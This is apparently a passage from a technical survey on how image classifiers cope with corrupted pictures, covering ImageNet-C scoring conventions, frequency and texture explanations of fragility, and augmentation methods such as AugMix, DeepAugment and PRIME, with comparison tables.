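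One alternative is to divide accuracy on corrupted pictures by accuracy on clean ones. In the worked example, the model keeps 58% of its clean accuracy and AlexNet keeps 42%, although their relative corruption errors are almost the same. Among the real networks, ResNet-50 keeps about 51% and AlexNet about 37%. Whether robustness "barely changed" from AlexNet to ResNet-50 therefore depends on whether one counts the points of accuracy lost or the share lost, and neither is obviously right. *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (2021) describes a third option, effective robustness. Researchers plot the accuracy of many models on the original and altered pictures, fit a curve, and score a new model by how far it lies above the curve. This doesn't rely on a single reference network, but the score depends on which models were used to fit the curve.

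Many papers use "mCE" for scores that are not divided by AlexNet's errors. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* uses it for a plain average over 19 corruptions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) also uses it for average error, and uses "relative mCE" for the plain difference from clean error. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (Lopes, Yin and colleagues, 2019) divides one version of its mCE by the errors of an ordinary ResNet-50. A standard ResNet-50 can therefore have an mCE of 76.7 (relative to AlexNet), about 61 (plain average), or 100 (relative to ResNet-50). Readers have to check the formula before comparing papers. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) helpfully reports both average corruption error and mCE.

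### Five severities in one number

Corruption error adds up a model's errors across the five severities and divides the sum by AlexNet's total, so the severe levels, where errors are largest, count most. In the worked example, the model makes 60% as many errors as AlexNet at severity 1 and 89% as many at severity 5, but its corruption error is a single figure, 73.7%, which doesn't show this variation. Dividing at each severity first and then averaging would give 71.5%.

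Leaving out severity levels shifts the score further. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (2021) uses only severities 2 and 5 to represent all five, and warns that its mCE is not comparable with others. The imaginary model's average error is 62.5% over these two levels and 56% over all five.

The severity levels also aren't comparable across corruptions, because someone chose the settings for each corruption program without a common unit of visible damage. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) observes that people can spot the fog in ImageNet-C at a glance even at the lowest strength. In *SwordBench*, the accuracy of CLIP, OpenAI's image-and-text model, dropped visibly from severity 3 under Gaussian noise but only from severity 4 under shot noise.

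Shen and colleagues drew corruption strengths from a continuous range and placed each picture on a scale of visible damage, then compared the result with ImageNet-C on nine corruption types. Their test sets covered more of the scale, and the ImageNet-C pictures clustered around different points on it. A network could fail at strengths between ImageNet-C's five presets and still have a good mCE, so a continuous range is the safer test for a system about to go into use, though ImageNet-C is easier to repeat exactly.

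### Stored files and fresh corruptions

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved ImageNet-C as JPEG files, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage, as their paper notes. Ford and colleagues found that this damage can greatly change a model's score. They trained an Inception v3, another convolutional network, on pictures with Gaussian noise, then tested it on noise added in the computer's memory just before the test and on the released files. At the strongest Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 57% in memory and 10% on the files, although people can hardly tell the two sets of pictures apart.

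The table gives accuracy for this network and for an Inception v3 with ordinary training.

| Test | Ordinary, in memory | Noise-trained, in memory | Ordinary, JPEG files | Noise-trained, JPEG files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, average of 5 severities | 40.3% | 67.5% | 36.6% | 40.3% |
| Contrast, severity 1 | 68.2% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 63.9% |
| Fog, severity 1 | 67.3% | 65.1% | 61.3% | 62.9% |
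| Fog, severity 5 | 51.0% | 39.6% | 42.9% | 40.3% |

Noise training gains 27 points on Gaussian noise when the images are corrupted in memory, but less than 4 on the saved JPEG files. For mild fog and mild contrast changes, the ordinary network is better in memory but worse on the files. A likely reason is that JPEG compression stores fine detail only roughly, so noise that was independent from pixel to pixel no longer is, and the noise-trained network had learned to handle only fresh noise. Geirhos and colleagues had found a similar failure in networks trained on one kind of noise and tested on another.

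Lopes and colleagues saw the same effect in their summary scores. They trained a ResNet-50 on Gaussian noise, and its mCE on the released files improved by about 2%, from 75.3 to 73.9. On uncompressed versions of 12 of the corruptions, with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the baseline, it improved from 100 to 89.8. Noise training looks much more effective in the second result, though some of the difference comes from the shorter list of corruptions and the different denominators.

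*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the stored and in-memory forms of nearly every corruption as separate tests. This seems right because scores from the two forms are not comparable, although the released files are not unrealistic, since many real photographs are also JPEG-compressed. The CIFAR-10-C files avoid this problem because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved them without compression.

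### Overlapping types, and the worst one

An average over 15 types treats them as 15 separate tests. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, showed that they are not. They measured a network's robustness to corruption c as R, its accuracy on pictures with that corruption divided by its accuracy on clean ones. They then trained a standard network on clean pictures, a second copy (m₁) partly on corruption c₁, and a third (m₂) partly on corruption c₂. The overlap between the two corruptions is

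$$O_{c_1,c_2}=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R^{m_1}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}{R^{m_2}_{c_2}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_2}}+\frac{R^{m_2}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}{R^{m_1}_{c_1}-R^{\text{std}}_{c_1}}\right)\right\}.$$

The first fraction is the gain in robustness to c₂ from training on c₁, divided by the gain from training on c₂ itself. The second fraction swaps c₁ and c₂. If training on defocus blur gives 60% of the gain on glass blur that training on glass blur gives, and the reverse figure is 40%, the overlap is 0.5. A corruption's overlap with itself is 1.

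Laugros and colleagues computed this for every pair of ImageNet-C types on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and got very similar results with two network designs. The noises, the blurs, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped strongly. The team put the three noises, the four blurs and pixelation in one group, and the other seven types in a second. They then compared a standard ResNet-50 with each of four ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained to resist corruption.

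| Network | Mean corruption error, noises, blurs and pixelation | Mean corruption error, other seven types |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81 | 73 |
| Trained partly on stylised pictures | 71 | 68 |
| AugMix | 66 | 65 |
| ANT | 60 | 68 |
| DeepAugment | 59 | 63 |

All four improved nearly twice as much or more on the first group as on the second. ANT, which trains on noise designed to be difficult, has a better full average than AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered copies of an image, but AugMix does better on the seven other types. A user concerned about snow, fog and daylight would therefore choose AugMix, even though ANT ranks higher on mCE.

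Some gains also come from a single family of corruptions. When Lopes and colleagues left the noise types out of the score, the uncompressed mCE of their noise-trained ResNet-50 rose from 89.8 to 99.1, so nearly all of its improvement came from noise.

Laugros and colleagues found that two simple corruptions did not overlap with any of the 15 in ImageNet-C: a uniform grey band around the edge of the picture, and a uniform grey square somewhere inside it. Three of the four specially trained networks did worse on both than the standard ResNet-50. Later benchmarks use different corruptions. ImageNet-C-bar uses ones that look unlike the original 15, and ImageNet-3DCC uses ones that take the depth of the scene into account.

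The worst result is worth reporting alongside the average, and it requires no measurements beyond those used to compute the mCE. ResNet-50's highest corruption error is 89, on glass blur, but its highest plain error is about 77%, on impulse noise. The worst corruption differs because corruption error is measured relative to AlexNet's error. Plain error is more useful to somebody who wants to use the classifier, because AlexNet is no longer the alternative.

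Accuracy on the worst corruption type can fall while average accuracy rises. Ford and colleagues used CIFAR-10-C to test a network trained on adversarial examples. Its average accuracy was 80.9%, against 76.3% for an ordinary network. Under the strongest contrast change, however, its accuracy was 55.3%, against 85.7% for the ordinary network.

### A probability for each picture

ImageNet-C tests each picture once at each setting. A recent alternative, probabilistic robustness, is based on many random alterations of the same picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, define it for a picture x with true label y as

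$$\mathrm{PR}(x,\gamma)=P_{\delta\sim \Pr(\cdot\mid x)}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big),$$

where δ is a random change no larger than γ, and Pr(·|x) is the rule by which the tester draws such changes. A value of 0.98 means that the classifier is right on 98% of the random versions. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) places the idea between average-case and worst-case scoring, because it requires a classifier to withstand most changes and tolerates a few failures.

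Two imaginary classifiers illustrate what this adds. One is right on 90% of the random versions of every picture, while the other is right on every version of 90% of the pictures and wrong on every version of the rest. Both have an average accuracy of 90%, but if a picture passes only when its probability of being classified correctly is at least 99%, the first classifier passes on none and the second on 90%. Which is preferable depends on the use. If a camera takes many frames of the same object, a majority vote could correct the first classifier's errors but not the second's.

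*PRBench* compares 229 networks on seven datasets. In most cases, training on adversarial examples raised this probability more than methods designed to raise it, but also lowered accuracy on clean pictures.

*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applied the score to PathMNIST, a set of small images of bowel tissue in nine classes. ResNet-18 correctly classified 90.7% of the clean test images. Its probabilistic robustness was 66.0% under defocus blur and 40.2% under motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images and scored higher under defocus blur, at 72.3%. But it scored only 40.7% under motion blur and was no better than ResNet-18 under changes of colour saturation.

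These figures give one number per network and corruption. The probability that a network classifies a random version of a picture correctly, averaged over a test set, is its accuracy on randomly corrupted pictures, which Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness already measures. The average doesn't show how much this probability varies from picture to picture. A hospital, for example, would need the share of tissue samples that a network gets right in 99% of random versions to know how many patients' images are unreliable.

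## Why does degrading an image confuse a network?

During training, a network learns any pattern that predicts the right labels, whether or not that pattern would survive noise or fog. Clean images contain many such patterns, some of them invisible to people, and a network that depends on fragile ones fails when a corruption destroys them. Researchers disagree about which patterns are fragile. One clue is that a network Ford and colleagues trained on noise did much better than an ordinary one on noisy images but worse on foggy ones.

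### Coarse and fine detail

Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, explained this trade-off in terms of spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness changes across a picture. The Fourier transform splits any picture into a sum of striped wave patterns, each with its own spacing, direction and strength. Widely spaced stripes, the low frequencies, make up gradual changes such as a pale sky above a dark field. Closely spaced stripes, the high frequencies, make up sharp edges, fur and grain. In a picture 224 pixels wide, a wave of frequency 1 goes from light to dark and back once across the width, and the highest frequency does so 112 times.

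Networks can use both low and high frequencies to classify images. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy exceeded 30% on pictures that kept only low frequencies and looked like globs of colour. It reached 50% on pictures that kept only high frequencies, in which people could see almost nothing.

The team then subtracted clean pictures from their corrupted copies and took the Fourier transform of the difference. Natural photographs have most of their strength at low frequencies. Gaussian noise has equal strength at all frequencies, so it swamps a photograph's faint high frequencies first. Many kinds of blur remove or change high frequencies, while fog and lower contrast mostly change low ones. Lowering contrast moves every pixel towards the average brightness, so the difference is a faint negative of the picture, with the same mostly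 low frequencies.

To find out which frequencies a network is sensitive to, they added one wave pattern at a time to the test pictures. For a picture X, the altered picture is

$$\tilde X_{i,j}=X+r\,v\,U_{i,j},$$

where $U_{i,j}$ is the wave pattern with frequencies i and j in the two directions, scaled to a norm of 1. The number v sets the strength, and r is +1 or −1 at random. The network's error rate for each pair (i, j) becomes one cell of a heat map, with the lowest frequencies in the centre. On ImageNet they used v = 15.7, which changes a typical pixel by about 18 steps out of 255.

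A ResNet-50 with ordinary training made many errors on all but the lowest-frequency waves. Some waves of this strength cut its accuracy below 30%, although people can still recognise the pictures. A ResNet-50 trained on Gaussian noise was much less sensitive to high-frequency waves but more sensitive to low-frequency ones. Random noise restricted to a narrow frequency band showed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the noise-trained one at the very lowest frequencies, but the noise-trained network did far better at high frequencies.

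Noise makes high frequencies unreliable, so a network trained on noisy pictures learns to ignore them and depends more on low frequencies, which fog and contrast changes damage. This explains the losses in fog. If that is right, filtering the input should produce similar gains and losses without noise training. Yin and colleagues therefore also trained networks whose input passed through a filter that removed either the high frequencies (low-pass) or only the very lowest ones (high-pass). The table gives the accuracy of their ResNet-50s on ImageNet pictures corrupted in memory, averaged over the five severities.

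| Test pictures | Ordinary training | Gaussian noise training | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 76.2% | 74.3% | 70.8% | 75.0% |
| Gaussian noise | 44.9% | 69.6% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
| Defocus blur | 50.2% | 52.9% | 58.0% | 44.1% |
| Frosted glass blur | 41.9% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 34.6% |
| JPEG | 66.3% | 70.0% | 56.9% | 63.9% |
| Fog | 57.2% | 47.4% | 40.3% | 64.6% |
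| Contrast | 44.5% | 35.8% | 34.7% | 49.1% |

The low-pass filter raised accuracy on noise and blur and lowered it on fog and contrast, while the high-pass filter did the opposite. On ImageNet, the high-pass filter raised accuracy by 7.4 points in fog and 4.6 points at low contrast. Yin and colleagues write that it lowered accuracy on every corruption, which is true of their CIFAR-10 results but not of ImageNet, so their case is stronger than they claimed. Their evidence also comes from intervention, since they changed which frequencies the network could use and accuracy moved in the predicted direction.

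JPEG compression fits this explanation less well. It damages fine detail, so the low-pass filter should have helped, but the filter lowered accuracy by 9 points. Noise training also did little for defocus blur and left accuracy under zoom blur unchanged at about 37%.

Fog exposes a larger gap in the frequency account, because training on noise with the same frequencies as fog does not make a network better at handling fog. Yin and colleagues trained a network on such "fog noise" for CIFAR-10. It became less sensitive to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy in fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the strongest. They suggest that a network can ignore high frequencies, because pictures contain so little there, but cannot ignore low ones. Another possible reason is that fog noise copies the strength of each wave but not the alignment of the waves, which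 gives fog its shape. Either way, the frequency account explains why noise training hurts in fog but not how to train for fog.

Networks also differ in which frequencies they are most sensitive to. In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) measured sensitivity at each frequency by taking the Fourier transform of the gradient, which shows how much the network's output would change with each input pixel. They found that this sensitivity depends on the dataset, the training method and the architecture, and that adding a term to the training objective to change it improved accuracy on robustness tests.

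A more recent training experiment shows the same pattern of gains and losses. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj, Prajaapat and colleagues (2025) imitated the poor vision of newborn babies. They showed their networks only blurred pictures for the first fifth of training, gradually reducing the blur, and then mixed some blurred pictures in with the sharp ones. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, average corruption error fell from 25.0% to 18.8%, while clean error rose from 5.2% to 6.9%. The network did better under noise, snow and frost, none of which it had trained on, but worse under changes of brightness and contrast. The gradual schedule seems to matter less than the blur itself, because a network that saw 20% blurred pictures throughout training had an average corruption error of 18.0%, against 17.6% for the gradual schedule in the same comparison.

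### Texture, shape and other biases

Another explanation is that networks recognise objects mainly by surface texture, such as an elephant's wrinkled skin, while people rely more on shape. Noise covers texture and blur smooths it away, so both would hurt networks more than people. Fog and brightness changes leave most texture visible, so texture explains less about why they hurt networks. Researchers measure this preference with pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture. Shape bias is the share of shape answers among all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It is 0.96 for people and 0.21 for an ordinary ResNet-50. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in how they were trained, and found that shape bias did not predict accuracy on corrupted pictures. The network with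 the highest shape bias (0.81), trained only on pictures repainted in artistic styles, got 39.8% of ImageNet-C pictures right, compared with 41.1% for the ordinary network. A network with a modern training recipe had a shape bias of only 0.17 and got 50.0% right. The most accurate network, at 59.5%, had a shape bias of 0.52.

The texture preference may be weaker than those mixed pictures suggest. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one kind of information at a time instead of setting shape against texture. When they smoothed out texture but kept edges, an ordinary ResNet-50 retained 80% of its original accuracy. When they cut each picture into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces, which breaks up small shapes but keeps the texture within each piece, it retained only 28%, compared with 62% for a ResNet-50 trained with a modern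 recipe and 76% for people. They also found that this kind of smoothing leaves about half of the fine detail in place, so the network may still have been using some texture. But the results suggest that small shapes and edges are at least as important to these networks as texture, and noise and blur damage those too.

Gavrikov and Keuper tested frequency preferences in the same way. They measured low-frequency bias as a network's accuracy on pictures that contain only low frequencies, divided by its accuracy on clean pictures. Across all 48 networks, this score had no meaningful relation to accuracy on corrupted and other difficult pictures. In an extreme example, the network adversarially trained against the strongest attacks scored 0.78, compared with 0.63 for the ordinary network, but got only 28.8% of ImageNet-C pictures right. Networks that could also make some use of high frequencies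 tended to be more robust, although even the best of them recognised only 9% of pictures from high frequencies alone.

These are correlations, and they do not contradict Yin and colleagues' explanation of which corruptions a network gets better or worse at handling. But they show that a network cannot become robust in general just by depending more on coarse detail.

### Which signals survive inside the network

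Corruption shifts the averages that many networks use to rescale their internal signals, and in CLIP it makes the representations of different pictures more alike. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, asked which individual signals survive. They call the output of one unit in a network a feature, and the whole computation that leads from the picture to that unit a pathway. To score a pathway P under one corruption, they take each test picture $x$ and its corrupted copy $x'$ and work out

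$$\frac{\lVert P(x)-P(x')\rVert}{\lVert x-x'\rVert}.$$

The top of the fraction is how much the feature changes, and the bottom is how much the picture changes. The pathway's score is this ratio averaged over all the test pictures. A low score means that the feature stays nearly the same even though the picture changes. A pathway counts as robust if its score is below a chosen threshold.

In a ResNet-18 with ordinary training, the share of robust features was high in the first layers and shrank with depth, with a similar pattern across all the corruption types in ImageNet-C. To check whether this affects the network's answers, Yang and colleagues ranked the pathways in the first stage of the network by their robustness scores. They kept the more robust half, set the outputs of the other half to zero, and trained a new final layer on clean pictures. Then they did the same with the less robust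 half. For all 15 corruption types, accuracy fell less from clean to corrupted pictures when they kept the more robust half.

This intervention is a stronger kind of evidence than a correlation across networks, but the smaller drop in accuracy is partly expected, because the researchers chose the robust half for having the outputs that corruption changed least. The drop can also be small because accuracy on clean pictures was already low. The experiment shows that instability in the first stage carries through to the final answer, but not why some pathways are unstable.

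A training method based on this finding modifies the network's first stage early in training. It keeps the half of the filters whose outputs vary least when noise and contrast changes are applied to the images. It replaces the other half with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of the ones it kept, and holds all of them fixed while the rest of the network trains. For a ResNet-50, this lowered mCE from 76.7 to 72.4, but also lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%.

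Tests on the smaller ResNet-18 suggest that selecting robust pathways accounts for only part of the gain. Selection alone raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 32.9% to 33.5%, and adding the altered copies raised it to 34.8%. When Yang and colleagues applied the method deep in the network instead of at the start, accuracy fell to 30.6%, which supports their view that the early layers matter most.

The gains also differ by corruption. The next table shows corruption error, relative to AlexNet, for two networks trained with a modern recipe.

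| Corruption | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | ConvNeXt-base, before | ConvNeXt-base, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 67.5 | 57.0 | 50.0 | 44.8 |
| Pixelation | 80.7 | 54.7 | 58.6 | 60.1 |
| Snow | 64.6 | 67.0 | 50.2 | 47.0 |
| Fog | 48.8 | 52.5 | 50.8 | 44.3 |
| Brightness | 46.4 | 50.2 | 39.4 | 38.4 |

The ResNet-50 improved most on noise and pixelation and got worse on snow, fog and brightness, much like a network trained on noise. Under the frequency account, we would expect this from a method that uses noise to choose its filters. But ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network, improved on fog and got slightly worse on pixelation, so the trade-off also depends on the network.

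### Do networks lose robustness as they train?

In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved* (2026), the same team, Yang, Shi and colleagues, also studied how the early layers change during training. They first compared a standard ResNet-50 with three that had stronger training, two with altered training images (AugMix and Mixup) and one with a modern recipe. The stronger training made features in the deeper layers hold up better under corruption but made almost no difference in the earliest layers.

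They then measured, throughout a ResNet-18's training, how similar its features were on clean and corrupted copies of the same pictures. In the early layers, similarity was highest near the start of training and then declined, more steeply for more severe corruptions. In the deeper layers, it rose and fell without a clear trend. They also froze early layers from different points in training and retrained the rest of the network around them. As they altered the input pictures, the network's loss, which measures how wrong its answers are, rose more sharply with early layers from later in training than with those from the start.

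They turned this into two training methods. One freezes the early layers soon after training begins and keeps training the deeper ones. The other trains normally for a while, resets the early layers to a saved earlier state, and then trains them very slowly. On a ResNet-50 trained for 90 epochs (passes through the training set), freezing raised ImageNet-C accuracy from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting raised it to 43.1%. Gains varied widely between networks. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, resetting lowered the average mCE over four corruption benchmarks from 88.0 to 76.5 for WideResNet-50 but only from 89.8 to 88.5 for MobileViT-S, a small network that combines convolution with a transformer.

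Heat maps like those of Yin and colleagues showed that both methods mainly reduced errors at middle and high frequencies. Yang and colleagues therefore expect the benefit to be clearest for corruptions that damage low-level visual detail, and they do not present the methods as a fix for changes in context or subject matter.

The interventions are good evidence that long training on clean pictures leaves the early layers more fragile. The evidence that those layers first learn something robust is weaker. In one test on a ResNet-18, Yang and colleagues froze the early layers at different points between epoch 0 and epoch 40. Every choice beat ordinary training, and the benefit shrank slightly the later they froze the layers. By their algorithm, freezing at epoch 0 leaves those layers with their random starting values, so the network benefited even when those layers had learned nothing.

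One of the 48 networks that Gavrikov and Keuper compared was a ResNet-50 whose convolution filters kept random values throughout training. It classified 45.2% of ImageNet-C images correctly, 4.1 points more than the ordinary ResNet-50, but its accuracy on clean images was 1.4 points lower. The two networks may have differed in other details of training, so this is only a hint. But if random filters do about as well as briefly trained ones, then the early layers become fragile because they adapt too closely to the fine detail of clean photographs, and there may be no early robustness to preserve.

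## How much does training on altered images help?

If networks fail on corrupted images because they rely on patterns found only in clean ones, a natural remedy is to alter the training images so that those patterns no longer predict the labels. Training on the test corruptions would spoil ImageNet-C as a test, and Geirhos and colleagues showed that a network trained on one kind of noise can still fail on another. Researchers have therefore looked for alterations that differ from the 15 benchmark types and vary too much for a network to memorise.

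### How AugMix works

Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, built altered pictures out of simple edits such as rotating, shifting and posterising, which reduces the number of brightness levels. They took the edits from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searches for the combination of edits that gives the best results. They left out edits that might overlap with ImageNet-C, such as changes of contrast, brightness and sharpness. For each training picture x, AugMix works as follows:

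1. Apply three separate chains of edits to x. Each chain consists of one, two or three randomly chosen edits in a row.
2. Draw three random weights that add up to 1, and use them to average the three results pixel by pixel.
3. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and blend the average with the original picture.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 to make a second altered version.
5. Run the original and both altered versions through the network. Adjust the parameters so that the original gets the right label and all three versions get similar predictions.

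Steps 1 to 3 amount to

$$x_{\text{augmix}} = m\,x+(1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3}w_i\,\text{chain}_i(x).$$

If the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and m is 0.4, the new picture is 40% original, 30% first chain, 18% second chain and 12% third chain. By default, every value of m is equally likely, so the original makes up half of the picture on average. Mixing in the original keeps the picture recognisable, whereas many edits in a row can distort it until it no longer fits its label.

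Step 5 uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}},y)+\lambda\cdot\tfrac13\Big(\mathrm{KL}[p_{\text{orig}}\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_1\|M]+\mathrm{KL}[p_2\|M]\Big).$$

p_orig, p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the network gives to each class for the three versions, M is their average, and λ sets the weight given to agreement. KL[p‖M] is the sum of p ln(p/M) over the classes, which grows as p moves away from M. The part multiplied by λ is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If the network is choosing between cat and dog, and gives "cat" 90% for the original and one altered version but 30% for the other, the divergence is about 0.19. It would be zero if all three predictions matched.

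Hendrycks and colleagues tested the parts of AugMix separately on CIFAR-10-C, using a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with wider layers. Its average corruption error was 26.9% with standard training and 17.0% when each picture went through one random chain of edits. Adding only the consistency loss to the chains lowered the error to 14.7%, adding only the mixing lowered it to 13.1%, and the full method lowered it to 11.2%. Random edits therefore produced almost two thirds of the gain on these small images. They seem to matter less on ImageNet, where random AutoAugment edits lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 76.1 and AugMix lowered it to 68.4, so random edits alone account for little more than a third of the gain.

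Training a classifier to make consistent predictions does not seem to be enough if the altered images lack variety. Hendrycks and Dietterich fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for five epochs to make its predictions on images with uniform noise match those on clean images. They tried three noise strengths and three loss weights, and every combination worsened the mCE.

AugMix also makes predictions steadier, lowering ResNet-50's mean flip rate on ImageNet-P from 57.2 to 37.4. On CIFAR-10-C, it reduced the typical gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy from 23.0 to 8.5 percentage points, averaged over four designs.

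### Noise, paintings and damaged networks

Gaussian noise training adds a random amount to every pixel, with a strength that varies from picture to picture. It makes a network ignore fine detail, which makes it less accurate on clean pictures. Patch Gaussian, introduced by Lopes and colleagues, adds the noise only inside a randomly placed square, so the network can still learn to use fine detail in the rest of the picture. With the noise types left out of the score, Patch Gaussian lowered a ResNet-50's uncompressed mCE from 100 to 96.9, compared with 99.1 for ordinary Gaussian noise, so most of its benefit is still on noise.

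Lopes and colleagues chose the strength and patch size by testing on Gaussian noise, to avoid tuning on the whole benchmark. This is only a partial safeguard, because Gaussian noise is one of the benchmark's 15 corruption types.

How much training on noisy images helps depends heavily on the settings. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found that well-tuned training with Gaussian and speckle noise easily matched the best earlier ResNet-50 results on ImageNet-C. They did better still with adversarial noise training (ANT), which looks for the noise distribution that is hardest for the network.

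Geirhos and colleagues made Stylized-ImageNet by using a style-transfer program to repaint ImageNet pictures in the manner of various artworks. This replaces surface textures but keeps the outlines of objects, with the aim of making networks rely less on texture. However, Gavrikov and Keuper found that a network's preference for shape over texture does not predict its accuracy on corrupted pictures. The variety of the repainted pictures may matter more.

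DeepAugment distorts training images with damaged neural networks. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) took two existing networks that output images, one for compressing images and one for sharpening low-resolution ones. They passed every training image through each network while randomly changing its internal workings, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output shows the same object with odd colours, smears or textures. Training on the clean images and both sets of distorted copies lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 60.4. Using the copies from only one network lowered it to 64.0 or 67.0, depending on the network.

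*PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-picked edits with three families of random transformations, which apply a random filter, shift pixels along a smooth random pattern, or change colours. Within each family, PRIME draws transformations from the most random distribution that fits set limits on strength and smoothness. Modas and colleagues chose the strengths by eye, making them as high as they could without hiding the object. Like AugMix, PRIME mixes the results of several chains of transformations with the original picture.

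The colour family is the least intuitive. It replaces each pixel value x, between 0 and 1, with

$$x+\sum_{n}\beta_n\sin(\pi n x),$$

where the βₙ are random numbers. When n is large, two nearly identical shades can end up far apart, so a smooth patch of sky may turn grainy. This probably explains why, on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the colour family alone raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on noisy pictures from 27.3% to 67.4%, although nobody had added noise during training.

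In *VITA*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2022) transferred alterations between pictures by subtracting a picture from its slightly rotated, cropped or adversarially altered copy and adding the difference to a different picture. A separate network then made the result look more natural. A ResNet-50 trained with these images had an mCE of 52.1 and a clean error of 25.4%.

### Gains on one network

Wang and colleagues collected published ResNet-50 results for 25 methods. Among the augmentation methods in their table, PRIME has the lowest mCE at 57.5, and AutoAugment has 72.7. Seven of the 25 methods have no mCE. The other mCE figures come from training runs that used different code and numbers of epochs, so the standard ResNet-50 does not always score 76.7.

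The standard network scored 80.6 in the *AugMix* experiments, with the same clean error of 23.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues also got 80.6 training with a different codebase in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. The next table therefore pairs each result with the standard network from the same comparison. The 75.3 baseline is from Lopes and colleagues.

| Training method | Standard mCE | mCE with method | Reduction | Clean error, standard → method |
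|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 75.3 | 73.9 | 2% | 23.6% → 24.4% |
| Patch Gaussian | 75.3 | 71.4 | 5% | 23.6% → 24.0% |
| AutoAugment, overlapping edits removed | 80.6 | 72.7 | 10% | 23.9% → 22.8% |
| Stylized-ImageNet plus ordinary pictures | 76.7 | 69.3 | 10% | 23.9% → 25.4% |
| Speckle noise | 76.7 | 68.3 | 11% | 23.9% → 24.2% |
| AugMix, original run | 80.6 | 68.4 | 15% | 23.9% → 22.4% |
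| AugMix, later comparison | 76.7 | 65.3 | 15% | 23.9% → 22.5% |
| DeepAugment | 76.7 | 60.4 | 21% | 23.9% → 23.3% |
| PRIME | 76.7 | 57.5 | 25% | 23.9% → 23.0% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 76.7 | 53.6 | 30% | 23.9% → 24.2% |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 76.7 | 51.3 | 33% | 23.9% → 24.5% |

AutoAugment (mCE 72.7) and Stylized-ImageNet (69.3) each lowered their own baseline by about 10%, so their scores differ mainly because their baselines did. AugMix also has two different scores, but both are 15% reductions. But comparing percentages does not remove every difference. Lopes and colleagues got an mCE of 67.4 with AutoAugment after 180 epochs, the same length of training as in *AugMix*. They had removed fewer of the edits that resemble ImageNet-C corruptions, which may partly explain their lower score.

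VITA's reduction in mCE is 35% or 32%, depending on which baseline applies. Chen and colleagues list it beside a standard network at 80.6 and DeepAugment at 60.4, but DeepAugment's own baseline was 76.7. Some survey entries also seem to combine separate experiments. For AFA, which adds wave patterns to the colour channels, Wang and colleagues list an average corruption error of 46.2% and an mCE of 68. PRIME has almost the same average error, 45%, but an mCE of 57.5, so AFA's two figures probably come from different training runs.

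All the augmentation results in the table date from 2019 to 2021. On the same network, Yang and colleagues' 2026 filter-replacing method lowers the mCE by only 6%. Among the methods that Wang and colleagues list, RoHL has the lowest mCE, 47.9. It includes a penalty on abrupt variation in the output of the network's first layer.

A large gap remains between accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures. Modas and colleagues report that PRIME raised ResNet-50's average accuracy on ImageNet-C from 38.1% to 55.0%, while its accuracy on clean pictures was 77.0%. DeepAugment and PRIME together reached only 59.9% on ImageNet-C.

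Training on adversarial examples raised ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 94.0 and its clean error to 46.2% in *The Many Faces of Robustness*.

### Which corruptions improve, and why

Hendrycks and colleagues measured ResNet-50's corruption errors in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. The next table averages these errors over each of the four families.

| Training method | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
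|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82 | 81 | 69 | 78 |
| Speckle noise | 51 | 78 | 68 | 73 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 67 | 75 | 66 | 69 |
| AugMix | 67 | 67 | 64 | 64 |
| DeepAugment | 49 | 68 | 58 | 63 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45 | 56 | 55 | 56 |

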